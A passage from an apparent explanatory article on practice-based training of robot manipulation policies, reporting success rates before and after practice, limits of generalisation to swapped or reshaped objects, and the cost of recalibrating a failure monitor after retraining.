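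On a physical two-armed robot, average success on two tasks rose from 33.5% to 73.5% after about six hours of practice. Each average comes from 15 rollouts per task. The increase from 27% to 80% on one task is unlikely to be chance, but the increase from 40% to 67% on the other could be. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, Kowshik and colleagues report 89.3% average success after practice, but this excludes a task involving a cup, a bowl and a dishwasher that every method always failed. Including it would lower the average to 67%.

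The trained policies kept most of their performance when objects changed colour or the instruction was reworded, which Kowshik and colleagues attribute to the frozen model. But they had clear limits when a change required different movements. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for two such changes.

| Change | Before practice, usual scene | Before practice, changed scene | After practice, usual scene | After practice, changed scene |
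|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places (5 tasks) | 38.9 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 |
| An object has a different shape (4 tasks) | 25.8 | 6.3 | 92.5 | 29.0 |

Practice made the policy much better in the scene where it practised, but it still failed every time two objects had swapped places. When objects had new shapes, most of its successes came from one task, putting a bowl in a drawer. It succeeded at that task in 90.7% of rollouts, probably because the same grasp worked, but in under 3% on two of the other three tasks. The policy also failed when an object was replaced with one of a different kind.

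Gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice helped. A policy trained this way from one demonstration handled large changes of position almost as well as one trained on 50. A robot that practises in a customer's kitchen should therefore practise with the cups in many places, including some where the household doesn't usually keep them.

Each retraining of the policy also changes the internal features that the monitor uses, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds. Podolinsky and colleagues report that VLA-TuG takes about seven seconds to retrain and two milliseconds to recalibrate. Collecting the rollouts takes far longer. At OpenVLA's reported pace of 2,500 rollouts in 100 hours, collecting 99 successes would take about four hours if the new policy never failed. The engineers would also need failed rollouts to check how many failures the monitor misses.
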